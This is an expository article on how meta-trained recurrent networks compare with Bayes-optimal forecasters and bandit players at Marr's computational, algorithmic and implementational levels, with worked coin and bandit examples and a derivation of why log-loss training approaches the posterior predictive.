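# Comparing learned agents with Bayes-optimal models at Marr's levels of analysis

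## Marr's three levels and the Bayes-optimal agent

A learned agent is a neural network trained to predict or act. A Bayes-optimal agent is a mathematically ideal forecaster or decision-maker, one that does best on average over a stated family of tasks when some facts about each task are hidden. On simple families of tasks, where the ideal has an exact solution, a trained network can match its behaviour very closely. This match leaves open how the network works internally, a question researchers often frame with the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in his book *Vision* (1982).

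Suppose someone picks a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, tosses it three times, and gets heads, tails, heads. A Bayesian formula gives a 3/5 chance of heads on the next toss. A small network trained on many such coins gives 0.6 or something very close to it. If the network and the formula also agree on every other sequence of tosses that anyone tries, do they compute the answer the same way?

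Whether the network works the same way as the Bayes-optimal formula depends on which of Marr's levels we compare them at. They might solve the same problem through different steps, or carry out the same steps in different materials.

### The cash register

Marr explained his levels using the example of a cash register. The computational level covers what a system does and why that is the right thing for it to do. A cash register performs addition, which maps two numbers to one, such as 3 and 4 to 7. Addition has properties that hold in any notation. For instance, the order of the numbers makes no difference, and adding zero changes nothing.

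Marr explains why a cash register should add rather than multiply by starting from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing and should not change the price of anything else. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not affect the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Someone who buys an item and returns it for a refund should end up having spent nothing. These rules correspond to the zero element, commutativity, associativity and inverses in arithmetic, and Marr concluded that they define addition. (Strictly, they don't single out addition, because the cube root of the sum of the cubes of two prices also obeys all four. If prices are in whole pence, a further rule that *n* one-penny sweets cost *n* pence leaves addition as the only option.) The argument derives the function from the demands of the task, without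 referring to how the machine works inside.

The algorithmic level describes the representation a system uses and the procedure that turns its input into output. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. Powers of ten are obvious in Arabic numerals, as powers of two are in binary. The procedure also depends on the notation. Cash registers usually work with decimal digits, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9. This method doesn't work on Roman numerals because they don't use place value.

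The implementational level concerns how the algorithm is physically realised. A child adding on paper and a cash register adding with transistors may follow the same carrying procedure. Marr also gives the example of a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to run a standard unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe. For a neural network, this level concerns the units and weights that carry out the computation.

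Marr held that several algorithms can usually carry out the same computation, and that the same algorithm can usually be implemented in several physical systems. One way of adding may be faster and another more tolerant of small errors in the data, and an engineer's choice between them may depend on the available hardware. He called the levels "coupled, but only loosely". The task and the hardware both influence the algorithm but don't fully determine it, so fully understanding a device requires an account at each level. He still thought the computational level was the place to begin. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, because the shape of a wing makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

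In an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), Marr listed four levels, with a separate one for the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms. Later researchers adopted the three-level version.

### Forecasting a coin of unknown bias

For the coin, the computational level starts with an inference problem. The forecaster does not know the coin's probability of heads, θ, but does know something about the supply of coins. A *prior* expresses that knowledge as a probability distribution over θ before any toss. Here the prior is uniform, meaning that every value of θ between 0 and 1 has equal density. It is written Beta(1,1) and belongs to the Beta family of distributions, which statisticians often use for unknown probabilities.

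The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed tosses for a given value of θ. A particular sequence of *n* tosses with *h* heads has likelihood

θ^h × (1 − θ)^(n−h),

so heads-tails-heads has likelihood θ²(1 − θ). Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. This gives the *posterior*, the distribution over θ in the light of the tosses. Since the uniform prior is flat, the posterior has the shape of the likelihood, and it is again a Beta distribution, Beta(h+1, n−h+1). For heads-tails-heads it is Beta(3,2), with its peak at 2/3 and a good deal of probability spread out on either side.

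A forecast of the next toss needs a single number. The *posterior predictive* supplies it by averaging θ over the posterior:

P(heads next) = ∫ θ · θ^h (1−θ)^(n−h) dθ ÷ ∫ θ^h (1−θ)^(n−h) dθ = (h + 1)/(n + 2).

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The integral of θ^a (1−θ)^b over that range equals a! b!/(a+b+1)!, and almost all the factors cancel in the division. Before any toss, the forecast is 1/2. It rises to 2/3 after heads, falls back to 1/2 after heads-tails, and reaches 3/5 after heads-tails-heads.

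The textbook chapter *Hierarchical generalization* explains the formula by treating the two parameters of a Beta prior as "virtual flips". The uniform prior adds one virtual heads and one virtual tails, and the forecast is the share of heads among all flips, real and virtual. The virtual flips matter most at the start. After a single flip that lands heads, the raw frequency of heads is 1, so a forecaster who used it would rule out tails.

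Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, apply the same recipe beyond coins, to any collection of hypotheses about the source of a sequence. The posterior predictive is the average of each hypothesis's forecast, weighted by the hypothesis's posterior probability. These weights change with every observation, so the averaged forecast adapts. They warn against the naive reading that averaging over all hypotheses would give one fixed, bland prediction.

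The formula needs only the number of tosses, *n*, and the number of heads, *h*. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both give the pair (3, 2), so they lead to the same forecast for the next toss and, if the same tosses follow, to the same later forecasts. A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of the history that keeps everything needed for optimal prediction or action, and the pair (*n*, *h*) is one for the coin. The complete list of tosses is also sufficient, but the pair is minimal because it keeps only what optimal forecasts require.

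### Optimal prediction and optimal action

"Optimal" needs a standard. For forecasts the usual one is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what then happened. A confident forecast that turns out right costs little, and a confident mistake costs a lot. Averaging over the hidden facts and over the sequences they produce gives the expected loss of a strategy π:

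expected loss = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) · loss(π, x),

where *x* is a whole sequence of observations, and where an integral replaces the sum over θ if, as with the coin, θ varies continuously. The Bayes-optimal agent for prediction is the one with the lowest expected loss, and under the log loss it is the one that outputs the posterior predictive. After heads-tails-heads, a forecast of 3/5 has an expected loss of about 0.673 on the next toss (with natural logarithms). Forecasting the raw frequency, 2/3, costs about 0.683. The gap is small, but no forecast goes below 0.673.

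An agent is Bayes-optimal only relative to a task distribution, the probability distribution from which the tasks are drawn. On a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a forecaster that always answers 0.9 beats the Bayes-optimal agent, but it does terribly on most other coins. If almost all the supplier's coins were fair, the optimal forecast after heads-tails-heads would stay close to 1/2. A claim that an agent is Bayes-optimal therefore has to specify both the task distribution and the loss.

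Acting adds a difficulty because an agent's choices affect what it observes. Rewards replace losses here. Ortega and colleagues describe the Bayes-optimal agent for action as one that always picks the action with the highest value, which is the expected sum of future rewards if the agent also chooses optimally later.

The standard small example is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Each lever pays 1 with a fixed probability that the player does not know, and otherwise pays nothing. The number of pulls is limited. On each pull, the player can exploit by choosing the lever that has looked better so far, or explore by trying the other in case it turns out better.

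Suppose that lever A has paid on 5 of 9 pulls and that nobody has tried lever B, with a uniform prior for each. By the coin formula, A pays next time with probability 6/11, about 0.545, and B with probability 1/2. A is therefore the better choice with one pull left, but B is the better first choice with two. Over two pulls, the expected total is about 1.09 when starting with A and about 1.11 when starting with B. If B pays, its estimated chance rises to 2/3 and the player stays with it; if B doesn't pay, the player returns to A. Pulling B first gives up a little expected reward for information that can improve the second choice. A player who considers only the next payoff, or who explores without regard to how many pulls remain, misses this tradeoff.

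Working backwards from the last pull, a method called dynamic programming, solves the problem in principle, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. The Gittins index is a shortcut for bandits in which rewards are discounted by a constant factor with each successive pull. It gives each lever a score that depends only on that lever's own record, and an optimal player pulls the lever with the higher score. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, used these indices to work out optimal play in the bandit tasks on which they tested neural networks. When each lever pays 1 or nothing and the two are independent, the agent needs to remember only four counts, the successes and failures of each lever.

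### The network as a state machine

The learned agents in these comparisons are mostly recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its internal state, from each step to the next. Mikulik and colleagues write its operation as two functions:

s_t = g_w(x_t, s_{t−1}), the update rule,

y_t = f_w(x_t, s_{t−1}), the output rule.

Here x_t is the current input, s_{t−1} the previous state, y_t the output, and *w* the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With the weights and the starting state fixed, the two rules define a state machine, a system with an internal state and rules for updating it on each input and producing outputs.

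The Bayesian coin forecaster is a state machine too. Its state (n, h) records the number of flips and the number of heads so far, starting at (0, 0). Heads moves it to (n+1, h+1), tails moves it to (n+1, h), and its forecast in state (n, h) is (h+1)/(n+2). Ortega and colleagues draw this machine as a lattice in which sequences with the same counts, such as heads-tails and tails-heads, lead to the same point. They also trained a network on the coin problem, using 20 LSTM (long short-term memory) cells, a common recurrent type. Each cell carries two numbers forward, so the network's state is a list of 40 real numbers, none of which was designed to count heads.

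Such a network learns through *meta-learning*, which means training on many tasks so that the network can adapt to a new one through its memory alone, with its weights fixed. For the coin, the training program starts each sequence by drawing a new θ from the prior and resetting the network's memory to the same starting state. It then simulates the tosses, has the network forecast each one before giving it the result, and adds up the log loss. The network receives only the tosses, never θ. After each batch of sequences, the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total loss. Ortega and colleagues used 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten tosses long.

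After training, the weights are fixed, but the network still moves its forecasts towards a new coin's bias, so this adaptation must happen in its state. "Learning" therefore refers both to the slow adjustment of weights over thousands of coins and to the quick adaptation to one coin over a handful of tosses. The quick adaptation requires variety in the training tasks, because a network trained on one coin of bias 0.7 could do perfectly well by always answering 0.7. Ortega and colleagues make the same point with mazes. An agent trained in a single maze learns the way through it, while one trained on a broad class of mazes learns a general strategy for exploring new ones.

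### How optimal models became computational-level accounts

Marr allowed for theories on which a computation is "optimal in some sense", but he did not require optimality. In his cash register example, the machine adds because addition fits the rules of shopping. The close tie between the computational level and optimality owes much to John R. Anderson's *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). Psychologists had mostly tried to predict behaviour from a model of mental mechanisms. Anderson's method, rational analysis, predicts it from the statistical structure of the environment to which the mind has adapted (*Is human cognition adaptive?*, 1991). Chater and Oaksford's *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition* (1999) lists the steps: specify the goals of the system, model its environment, assume as little as possible about computational limits, derive the optimal behaviour, compare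 it with the data, and then refine the theory and repeat.

Memory was an early application. Searching for a stored item has a cost C and finding it brings a gain G, so the search is worthwhile only while pG ≥ C, where *p* is the probability that the item will be needed. That probability tends to fall with the time since the item was last needed, so gradual forgetting looks like a sensible policy, whereas psychologists had tended to see it as a side effect of faulty storage or retrieval. Chater and Oaksford call this style of explanation purposive because it explains a process by the problem it solves, as when a biologist says that the heart is there to pump blood. They also class Marr's computational level as purposive, in contrast to mechanistic explanation, which appeals to internal causes.

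Most problems that minds face involve uncertainty, and the optimal way to handle uncertainty is generally Bayesian. In *Bayesian models of cognition*, Griffiths, Kemp and Tenenbaum therefore build models on the assumption that human learning and inference approximately follow Bayesian principles. When Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) applied Marr's levels to AI systems in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, they described the computational level as the problem a system solves together with its ideal solution. This made optimality part of the description of the level, rather than one possible kind of argument at that level, a step that not all critics of Bayesian models accept. Ku and colleagues do not require the system to reach the ideal. They argue that a Bayesian model can be useful even for a system that only roughly approximates it, because differences between the system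 and the model identify behaviour that needs an explanation at another level.

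## What a comparison at the computational level claims

To compare a learned agent with a Bayes-optimal agent, an experimenter first gives both the same histories and measures how far apart their forecasts or actions are. A close match supports the claim that, for tasks from distribution *D*, under loss *L*, and on histories in the set *H*, the learned agent's outputs lie within a distance ε of the Bayes-optimal agent's. The two agents are then *behaviourally equivalent* over *H*, exactly if ε is zero and approximately if it is small.

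People often shorten this to "the network is Bayes-optimal", which omits *D*, *L*, *H* and ε. Changing any of them gives a different claim, which may be false even if the original is true.

### Changing the parameters

After a single toss that lands heads, a network that has learned the coin rule (h+1)/(n+2) perfectly gives 2/3, the optimal forecast if every bias is equally likely. Mikulik and colleagues also used a Beta(0.5,0.5) prior, under which strongly biased coins are common, and a Beta(1,5) prior, under which most coins favour tails. For a Beta(α,β) prior the optimal forecast is (α+h)/(α+β+n), so after one head it is 3/4 under Beta(0.5,0.5) and 2/7 under Beta(1,5). The same network's output of 2/3 is therefore a little too low under Beta(0.5,0.5) and far too high under Beta(1,5).

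Changing the loss can matter just as much. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, then after heads-tails-heads a forecast of 3/5 has an expected penalty of 0.48, while a forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.4. The best policy is now to give the likelier side probability 1, so the network that was optimal under the log loss no longer is. Squared error leaves 3/5 as the best forecast but changes which errors count as large. Forecasting 3/4 when 2/3 is optimal is about seventy times worse in squared error than forecasting 0.0001 when 0.01 is optimal, but under the log loss the second error is about twice as bad as the first.

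The tester has to choose how long the histories are and how to sample them. Mikulik and colleagues trained their networks on episodes of 20 steps and plotted example episodes of 30. A match over the last ten steps is a separate finding because training never covered those steps. If the tester draws each coin from the uniform supply, 19 heads in a row turn up in one episode out of 20. If the tester uses only fair coins, they turn up in about one in 524,000. A network that makes errors after long runs of heads would quickly fail the first test but almost certainly pass the second.

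### Distance between forecasts

For forecasts, the usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. If *p* is the optimal probability of heads and *q* the learned agent's, it is

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

Suppose the coins come from the uniform supply, but the learned agent forecasts as if they came from the Beta(0.5,0.5) supply. After one head, *p* is 2/3 and *q* is 3/4, so the divergence is

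(2/3) ln(8/9) + (1/3) ln(4/3) ≈ −0.0785 + 0.0959 ≈ 0.017 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This number is the extra log loss that the learned agent should expect on the next toss, compared with the optimal forecaster. The order of the two arguments matters slightly. If the coins really came from the Beta(0.5,0.5) supply and the agent gave 2/3, the divergence would be 0.016.

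An episode contains many forecasts, so Mikulik and colleagues add up the divergences within each episode and average the totals over *K* episodes:

d = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_t D(optimal forecast at step t ‖ learned forecast at step t).

Before any toss, both coin forecasters give 1/2, so the first forecast adds nothing to the summed divergence. The second adds 0.0174 nats whichever way the first toss fell. At the third, the forecasters agree if the tosses so far were one head and one tail. In the other two-thirds of episodes, the first two tosses match, and the forecasters put the chance of a third matching toss at 3/4 and 5/6, a divergence of 0.0223 nats. Averaged over all episodes, the third forecast adds 0.0149 nats, which brings the total to about 0.032. The total keeps growing with episode length but never exceeds ln π − 1, about 0.145 nats, which is the divergence between the two priors. Because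 a mistaken prior adds less divergence per toss as evidence comes in, a summed divergence means little unless the episode length is reported with it.

### Distance between players of a bandit

This measure doesn't work for actions, because it can be large even when both players are optimal. On the first pull of a two-armed bandit with the same prior for both levers, either lever gives the same expected reward, so an optimal player can begin with A, begin with B or flip a coin. If the reference player always begins with A and the learned agent splits its first pull evenly, the KL divergence between their action probabilities is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, which is forty times the gap in the coin example. If the learned agent always begins with B, the divergence is infinite, because the agent gives no probability to the reference player's choice.

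Mikulik and colleagues therefore compare what the players earn:

d = |(1/K) Σ_k Σ_t (optimal agent's reward at step t − learned agent's reward at step t)|.

All optimal policies have the same expected reward, so different choices between equally good actions don't affect a comparison of expected rewards. To reduce the effect of luck, each pull is scored by the chosen lever's true expected payoff, which the agents never see, instead of the payoff received.

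Players can behave quite differently and still earn similar rewards. With 20 pulls and uniform priors, a player who picks levers at random earns 10 payoffs on average, and one who knows the better lever from the start earns about 13.3. Skill can therefore add at most about 3.3 payoffs on average, and many individual errors lose only a small part of that. In the earlier example with two pulls left, starting with the familiar lever A instead of the untried B lost only about 0.015 of a payoff on average. If the two levers pay equally often, pulling at random does as well on average as any other strategy.

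Differences can also cancel because the formula averages over episodes before taking the absolute value. A stubborn player's gains in episodes where its favourite lever is the better one offset some of its losses elsewhere. Because each player's choices determine what it sees next, the comparison also gives no information about how a network would act on records that it never produces. The formula adds up rewards without discounting, although Mikulik and colleagues trained the players to maximise rewards discounted by a factor of 0.95 per pull, and the reference player's Gittins indices are also based on discounted rewards. A learned agent could therefore in principle outscore the reference player on total undiscounted reward, and the absolute value would count the surplus as distance.

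### Same outputs, same function, same problem

Even a well-measured match is easy to overinterpret. "Doing the same thing" can refer to at least three claims, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the two agents gave the same outputs on the histories tested. An episode of 20 coin tosses has 1,048,575 possible histories after which the agent must forecast the next toss, including the empty one. A test of 500 episodes, the number Mikulik and colleagues used, covers at most 10,000 of them, less than 1 per cent. That is enough to estimate an average distance, because the most frequent histories count most towards the average.

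A stronger claim is that the two agents compute the same function, meaning that they agree on every possible history. A network could follow the coin rule everywhere except after one particular ordering of ten heads and nine tails, where it gives 0.01. Under the uniform supply, that history comes up once in about 1.85 million episodes. A test of 500 episodes has roughly a 1 in 3,700 chance of including it, and the average distance over all episodes is practically zero, but the claim is still false. If histories can be of any length, the claim is false of every network that runs on a digital computer. Such a network has finitely many states, so some two runs of heads of different lengths must leave it in the same state. It then gives the same forecast after both, although the rule requires different ones.

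Even if a learned agent and a Bayes-optimal model agreed on every input, their agreement would only be extensional, meaning that they give the same outputs but may use different procedures. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which sorts objections to digital consciousness by Marr's levels, treats a function as a set of input-output pairs and gives the example of bubble sort and merge sort, two different procedures that produce the same sorted list.

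The third claim is that the agents solve the same problem for the same reason. An old example from probability theory, Pólya's urn, shows why this doesn't follow from the second. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After *n* draws, *h* of them red, the urn holds h+1 red balls out of n+2, so the chance of red on the next draw is (h+1)/(n+2). This is the same as the coin formula for every history. The formula is right for the coin because it averages over a fixed bias that the forecaster doesn't know, whereas for the urn it is the actual proportion of red balls, which changes at every draw and which anyone who has kept count knows exactly. Ideal forecasters for the coin and the urn therefore solve different problems, even though their outputs are indistinguishable.

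The third claim can also hold when the first fails. For example, a network halfway through its training on coins has the same problem to solve as the Bayes-optimal forecaster but solves it less well.

### What belongs to Marr's first level

Which of these claims is a claim about the computational level? Researchers disagree, mostly because they disagree about what Marr put there.

On one reading, the computational level is only a system's input-output function. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) counts two systems that compute the same function as agreeing at the computational level, whatever goes on inside them. Its example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices better than models designed for the individual tasks,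 and the paper describes this as agreement at the computational level only. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, likewise equates Marr's computational level with a "behavioural" level that describes a system by its inputs and outputs. It makes this precise through coarse-graining, which means grouping things that are alike in a chosen respect. The algorithmic level groups all physical systems that run the same algorithm, and the computational level groups all algorithms that compute the same function.

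Shagrir and Bechtel explain in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* that the philosopher Frances Egan defends a version of this view for vision. On her account, the computational theory of the retina specifies a mathematical filter, and the fact that the filter's inputs stand for light intensities is not part of that theory. Shagrir and Bechtel accept this as a good account of half of Marr's first level, but it leaves out the other half, the "why" that Marr (1982) asked for. They note that, after describing the outputs of his visual filters, Marr insisted that calling them edges must first be justified.

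Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, explain why a system computes a particular function by looking at its environment. In one of their examples, a group of brain cells that helps to control eye movements receives signals for the eye's velocity and integrates them to produce signals for its position. Integration is the right function because the eye's position is the integral of its velocity, so the relation between the signals mirrors a relation in the world. They also find that Marr's theories describe the function a system actually computes, if in idealised form, while Bayesian models describe the function it should compute and assume that the system comes close to it. Comparing the outputs of a learned agent with those of an optimal one tests that assumption.

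In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) make a similar demand of research on reading. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability in context, the same quantity as the log loss of a coin forecast, and many psycholinguists use it to predict how hard a word is to read. They often take the probabilities from whichever language model best fits the reading data and call the result a computational-level theory. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object that such a theory must state the goal of the computation, why that goal is appropriate, and the logic of the strategy for reaching it. Similar probabilities from different models provide none of this. They go further than Marr, though, by requiring researchers to understand what happens between a model's input and output before using it even at this level. Much of that understanding would belong to Marr's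 second level.

Machine-learning researchers tend to take an intermediate view. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, define the computational level by a system's goal, its inputs and outputs, and the mathematics that expresses the goal. For DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, the goal is to choose actions that maximise reward. This definition covers more than a list of input-output pairs, but it doesn't cover why the goal suits the environment. Hamrick and Mohamed use it to address the complaint that DQN does not really know what a ball or a paddle is, and one answer is that nobody gave DQN the goal of knowing this.

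### A network that is right by accident

Suppose someone gives an untrained network with random weights a record of coin tosses and finds that its output equals (h+1)/(n+2) on every history of up to 20 tosses. This is extremely unlikely but possible.

On the input-output reading, this network agrees perfectly with the Bayes-optimal forecaster at the computational level over those histories, which completes the comparison. On the other reading, only the "what" agrees so far, and the "why" involves two questions. The first is whether the function is appropriate for forecasting these coins, and it is, by the same derivation as for any other forecaster. The second is whether the network computes the function *because* it is appropriate, and it doesn't. The two questions are hard to separate in Bechtel and Shagrir's eye-movement example, since the system is plainly for moving the eyes. Their account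 mainly addresses the first question, so what it implies about the accidental network depends on whether forecasting coins counts as the network's task at all, when someone could as easily connect the network to Pólya's urn.

The input-output reading is precise and needs no facts about a system's history or purpose. But it makes "computational level" another word for behaviour, and it leaves out the argument that shopping calls for addition, which Marr called the computational theory of the cash register. His text supports the fuller reading. It seems clearer to call agreement in outputs behavioural equivalence, and to speak of agreement at the computational level only when there is also an argument from the task.

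For a trained network, that argument can usually be made, because its designers chose and wrote down the task distribution and the loss. Psychologists have to infer the equivalent facts about people. For Centaur, the conclusion depends on which reading is used. Richardson and colleagues report that the model often still fits people's choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading. If it is not using the instructions, it may not be solving the same problem as the people, and on the fuller reading even the agreement at the computational level is in doubt.

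### "At their computational level"

Mikulik and colleagues cite Marr's *Vision* when they say they want to "compare agents at their computational level". They then describe a test of simulation, in which they look for a mapping from one agent's internal states to the other's that preserves both the outputs and the transitions between states. In Marr's division, an internal state that stands for the tosses so far is a representation and a rule for updating it is part of an algorithm, so both belong to the second level.

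The test can separate agents that compute the same function. A forecaster that stores the full list of tosses and one that stores only the counts (*n*, *h*) give identical forecasts. But no such mapping exists from the counts to the lists, because the state (2, 1) would have to map to both heads-tails and tails-heads. If the computational level were just the input-output function, the comparison of outputs that Mikulik and colleagues also made would have been enough, and mapping the states would have been unnecessary.

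The phrase can also be read more charitably. Marr included in his first level the "logic of the strategy" by which a system can carry out its computation. For the coin, that logic might be to keep a running summary of the evidence and base each forecast on it. The two counts come from the structure of the problem, and the mapping leaves open the number format and the method of adding. In this sense, Mikulik and colleagues test whether a network follows the optimal agent's abstract strategy, a coarser question than whether it runs the same algorithm in full. They may also simply mean "computational" as computer scientists do, since they refer elsewhere to the agents' "computational structure".

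This explains the citation, but the result is about more than behaviour. Mikulik and colleagues present shared structure as a separate finding from the agents' similar behaviour, and it needs its own evidence from inside the network.

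## Why training pushes agents towards Bayes-optimal behaviour

Networks trained on many tasks often come close to Bayes-optimal forecasts because of the loss that training reduces. Ortega and colleagues showed that the average log loss over a task distribution is the sum of a term that is the same for every forecaster and a term that measures how far the agent's forecasts are from the posterior predictive. An agent can therefore lower its average loss only by moving closer to the Bayes-optimal forecaster.

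### Splitting the log loss

As before, P(θ) is the prior over tasks and P(x | θ) the probability of the observations in task θ. Let x_<t stand for the observations before step *t*, and π(x_t | x_<t) for the probability that the agent gives to the next one. The agent's expected loss at step *t* is

L_t = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x_<t, x_t | θ) · [−ln π(x_t | x_<t)].

The term in brackets does not depend on θ, because the agent never receives θ. The sum over θ can therefore come first. It turns P(θ) P(x_<t, x_t | θ) into P(x_<t, x_t), which is how often this sequence turns up across all tasks taken together. That frequency is the frequency of the history, P(x_<t), times the frequency of the next observation among the tasks that produced this history:

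P(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x_<t, x_t | θ) ÷ Σ_θ P(θ) P(x_<t | θ).

This ratio is the posterior predictive. For the coin, it is the ratio of integrals that gave (h+1)/(n+2).

The last step is to compare the agent's loss with the loss of the posterior predictive itself, by writing −ln π as −ln P + ln(P/π). The result is

L_t = Σ P(x_<t) · [ H(P(· | x_<t)) + D(P(· | x_<t) ‖ π(· | x_<t)) ],

where the sum runs over histories. *H* is the entropy of the posterior predictive, the loss that remains even for an ideal forecaster because the next observation is uncertain. No choice of π changes it. *D* is the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The minimum therefore has π equal to the posterior predictive after every history that has a positive probability.

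*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) gives a simplified version of this argument for psychologists and credits Aitchison (1975) with proving the underlying theorem.

### The first two tosses

With the uniform supply of coins, the agent's forecast of heads is q before the first toss. Before the second toss, the forecast is q_H if the first landed heads and q_T if it landed tails.

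Heads and tails are equally likely on the first toss, so the expected loss is −½ ln q − ½ ln(1−q). This is lowest at q = 1/2, where it equals ln 2, about 0.693 nats.

For the second toss, averaging over θ gives the probability of each pair. Two heads have probability ∫θ² dθ = 1/3, and so do two tails. Heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability ∫θ(1−θ) dθ = 1/6. The expected loss on the second toss is then

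−(1/3) ln q_H − (1/6) ln(1−q_H) − (1/6) ln q_T − (1/3) ln(1−q_T).

Setting the derivative with respect to q_H to zero gives (1/3)/q_H = (1/6)/(1−q_H), so q_H = 2/3. By symmetry, q_T = 1/3. These are the values of (h+1)/(n+2) after one toss, and an agent that uses them has an expected loss of 0.637 nats on the second toss. An agent that always answers 1/2 has an expected loss of 0.693 nats. The difference, 0.057 nats after rounding, is the KL divergence from a forecast of 2/3 to one of 1/2.

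### Where Bayes' rule comes in

Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because sampling the tasks already applies it. Suppose the training program tosses a million coins twice each. About 500,000 land heads first, and about 333,000 of those land heads again, which is a fraction of 2/3 that the program never calculates. Coins of bias 0.9 and 0.1 are equally common in the supply, but among the coins that landed heads first, those of bias 0.9 are nine times as common as those of bias 0.1. Selecting the coins that fit the history multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and counting within the selected group rescales the result.

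Training adjusts the weights using only the outcomes. After a first toss of heads, a second heads pushes the forecast q_H up with strength 1/q_H, and a tails pushes it down with strength 1/(1−q_H). When q_H is 1/2, the two pushes are equally strong, but heads comes up twice as often as tails, so q_H rises on average. When q_H is 2/3, the downward pushes are twice as strong as the upward ones but happen half as often, so the two balance on average.

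This balancing would happen separately for each history if the network were a table with one entry per history. Among the 100,000 sequences that Ortega and colleagues used, the rarest nine-toss histories, particular orderings with four or five heads, should each appear about 79 times. A frequency estimated from 79 coins is accurate only to within about 0.06, so to forecast better than that, the network has to treat similar histories alike. For longer sequences, most histories never appear, and the network has to rely almost entirely on what it learned from similar ones.

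### The same argument for rewards

Ortega and colleagues extend the result to agents that act. The training program again draws a task and lets the agent play, and training raises the reward averaged over tasks. The probability of a record of actions and payoffs is the product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the task's probabilities for the payoffs. Only the payoff probabilities depend on θ, so the action probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule, and the agent's choices alone are no evidence about the task. Once we sum over θ, the agent is in effect playing a single averaged game in which each lever pays with its posterior predictive probability. The best strategy for that game is the Bayes-optimal one.

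The shortfall also has a counterpart to the KL term. Without discounting, an agent's expected reward falls below the optimum by

E_π Σ_t [ V(h_t) − Q(h_t, a_t) ],

where V is the expected future reward of the best action after history h_t, and Q is that of the action the agent took, assuming optimal play afterwards in both cases. Each difference is zero if the action is among the best, even when several actions tie, as they do on the first pull when both levers have the same prior. The optimum therefore need not be unique. The log loss allows no such freedom, because only one forecast brings the KL divergence to zero.

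The average in this formula is taken over the agent's own play. An optimal agent that always opens with A never produces a record that begins with B, so training does not push it to play well from such a record.

### Three conditions

The derivation identifies the best possible forecaster. Whether a particular network ends up near it depends on what the network can compute, whether training finds the right weights, and where the test tasks come from.

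Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, prove the same identity for networks that predict a missing label from a dataset. They conclude that the network that minimises the loss matches the posterior predictive only if some setting of its weights can produce it. For example, a coin network that could use only the most recent toss would do best to give heads a probability of 2/3 after heads and 1/3 after tails, however long the sequence. After 19 straight heads the optimal forecast is 20/21, but the network would still give 2/3. The form of the output matters too. In an example from Binz and colleagues, the mean length of an insect species varies around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The optimal forecast for the first insect is a normal distribution with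 a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of about 3.6 cm. After insects of 16, 12 and 15 cm, the forecast's mean is 13.8 cm and its standard deviation is about 2.3 cm. A network that could adjust only the mean could not match both forecasts.

Binz and colleagues consider this condition fairly harmless, because wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function. They are more cautious about whether training finds the optimum. They know of no theorem that guarantees it, although in practice training often comes close, as Mikulik and colleagues found for recurrent networks. The identity weights each history's KL divergence by the history's probability, so errors on rare histories hardly affect the loss and may survive training. For the earlier network that goes wrong only after one ordering of ten heads and nine tails, the divergence at that point is about 1.7 nats, but the average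 loss per episode rises by less than a millionth of a nat, which is too little for training to correct in practice.

The last condition is that test tasks come from the training distribution, because the average is taken over that distribution. Training on too few different coins pushes a network towards the best forecasts for those coins, which may differ from the best forecasts for the supply.

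### Histories that training never produces

Suppose the supplier sells only two-headed and two-tailed coins, in equal numbers. The optimal forecast is 1/2 for the first toss, and after that it gives probability 1 to a repeat of the first result. Neither kind of coin can produce heads-tails, so that history has probability zero. Its term in the loss is multiplied by zero, and the forecast made after it has no effect on the loss. The posterior predictive after heads-tails is also undefined, because Bayes' rule gives 0/0. Müller and colleagues therefore limit their result to datasets for which the posterior predictive is defined.

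A history can also be absent from training even though the Bayesian answer is clear. After 30 heads in 40 tosses, the coin formula gives 31/42. A network trained on ten-toss episodes was never trained to make that forecast, so the derivation gives no reason to expect the forecast to be right. In both cases the network still outputs a number, which depends on its architecture, its initial weights and what it learned from other histories. The number may be sensible, but explaining why requires an argument about how the network generalises.

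### From forecasts to memory

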